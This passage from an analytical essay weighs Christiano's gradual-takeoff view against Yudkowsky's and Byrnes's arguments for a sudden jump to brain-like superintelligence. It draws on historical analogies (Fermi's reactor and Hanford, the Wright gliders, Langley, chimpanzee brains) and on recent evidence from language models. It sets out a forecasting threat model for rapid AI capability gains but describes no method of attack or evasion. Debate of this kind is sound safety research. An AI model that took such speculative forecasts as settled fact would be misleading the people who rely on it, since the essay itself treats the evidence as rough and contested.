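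Later events favour Christiano's view. The first reactor's half a watt was too little to be useful, so the United States built a larger reactor in Tennessee, which started in November 1943, and then a far more powerful one at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium for bombs. The Hanford reactor started in September 1944, ran for some hours, and then slowly shut down because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing neutrons. The Tennessee reactor had been running for ten months, but at too low a power to make the problem obvious. The engineers at Hanford could correct it because DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for, as a precaution.

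The first reactor worked at once because one well-understood number determined whether it would. Language model developers can similarly forecast loss, but they can't use that forecast to predict when a particular ability will appear. Nobody yet knows which quantity to track for a brain-like AI.

### The Wrights' gliders

Yudkowsky's other example was the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903. He said, correctly, that the Wrights had built prototypes but none that flew 80 per cent slower. A wing's lift is proportional to the square of its speed, so at a fifth of the speed it produces a twenty-fifth of the lift, which is too little to get the aeroplane off the ground.

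The Wrights got around this by leaving out the engine. They flew gliders in 1900, 1901 and 1902, using a hill and a strong wind for speed. The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. They built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, tested about 200 small wing shapes in it, and designed the next glider from their own figures. In the autumn of 1902 they made between 700 and 1,000 flights with it, the longest more than 600 feet. It tended to slide sideways into the ground in turns, which they fixed by making the tail movable.

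The 1902 glider carried a pilot who could steer it, so it did much of what the Flyer was meant to do. I consider it a working intermediate system, which makes the Flyer a weaker example for Yudkowsky than the reactor. But the glider had no commercial value and most people had never heard of it, so Byrnes could fairly cite it as the kind of predecessor he expects.

The engine and propellers were new in 1903, and the Wrights had tested them only on the ground. On 14 December the Flyer climbed too steeply, stalled and came down after about three seconds. Three days later it made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. It was very hard to control, and it took the brothers two more aeroplanes to get one that could fly until its fuel ran out. In October 1905 that aeroplane covered 24 miles in 39 minutes. Christiano cited this history against Yudkowsky, saying that the Flyer had to become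 much better before it mattered, and that aviation grew into an industry in the meantime.

It also matters which weaker system people run, as the failure of one of the Wrights' rivals shows. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model more than half a mile in 1896. He then scaled the design up to carry a man, skipping piloted gliders. The machine fell into the Potomac on both attempts in late 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Langley's model was a working powered aeroplane, which the Wrights didn't have until the Flyer, but a pilot couldn't use it to learn how to keep his balance.

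### Human brains and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky's most important example was the chimpanzee. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that people have, but less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Since a small change to a brain had produced a huge range of new abilities, he reasoned, a small change to an AI might do the same. Byrnes relies on the same fact when he argues that the core of intelligence must be simple.

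Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the ability to do science or build power stations. Chimpanzees might have been much more useful if it had, and AI developers are trying to produce useful systems at every stage. This reasonably explains why AI might develop more smoothly than brains did, but the comparison with chimpanzees still suggests that a small change in design can sometimes have very large effects. Whether AI developers will come across such a change, and whether they will have sold many weaker systems by then, depends on the route they take.

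### What would count as evidence

Christiano's view would be more plausible if the first brain-like systems were expensive, useful and flawed. For example, a company might add a new learning method to a language model, sell the combination for several years, and need hundreds of small inventions to get it from the level of a poor researcher to that of a good one. The more separate inventions it took, the less plausible a simple core would be.

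Byrnes's view would gain support if language models stopped improving at long independent projects even with much more computing power. It would gain more if a small group then published a method that learned a difficult subject from scratch on a few chips, and other groups quickly extended it to unrelated subjects without much new research. A capable simulation built from a theory of the cortex would be stronger evidence still. If he is right, the clearest of these signs might come only months before a superintelligence.

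Researchers with a promising brain-like model might get earlier evidence by removing one component at a time. If each removal made the model a little worse, partial versions could probably have been useful, as Christiano expects. If most removals made it useless, its predecessors would have looked irrelevant. Gundlach's small language model still learned without its modern techniques, though less efficiently. That result fits Christiano's picture, but it isn't evidence about a model that works differently.

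### What language models have shown so far

By 2026 language models had developed much as Christiano expected. Companies invested enormous sums and released one useful model after another, each slightly better than the last. Greenblatt counted the investment as evidence against the older picture of a sudden takeoff, since Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have large economic effects before one. He thought it should shift the odds by about two to one, which would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff only from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent.

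In 2022 Christiano gave an AI about an 8 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which roughly cancels the previous result, though these numbers are only rough. The Olympiad result shows that abilities can arrive sooner than Christiano thought, but not that they arrive without useful predecessors, since both companies had been selling weaker models for years.

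Neither result is much evidence for or against Byrnes's forecast. He agrees that language models improve gradually, which he attributes to their dependence on ever more data and computing power. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argued that the long series of algorithmic improvements people see in language models comes partly from this dependence, and so wouldn't carry over to a brain-like AI. Gundlach's finding that the largest gains depended on scale gives his argument some support. But the argument also means that no amount of steady progress in language models could count against the second half of his forecast.

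The first half is easier to test. If language models learned to run large projects for years without help, Byrnes's premise would be false, and the new kind of AI might never be needed. They hadn't done so by 2026. The two agent-written papers in Kirgis's trial failed because the agents gave up on good directions too early, as Byrnes would predict. But developers have often reduced this kind of weakness in later models, so the failures are only limited evidence for his premise.

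Language models could also find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries. If he is wrong about this but right about the simple core, the last stretch could be shorter than he says. A thousand AIs doing research at a person's pace would complete 30 person-years of work in 11 days, less time than his estimate for one training run. Christiano would then be right that useful AI came first and had already changed the world. But those systems would be language models, and what their developers had learned about making them safe might not apply to the system that came next.
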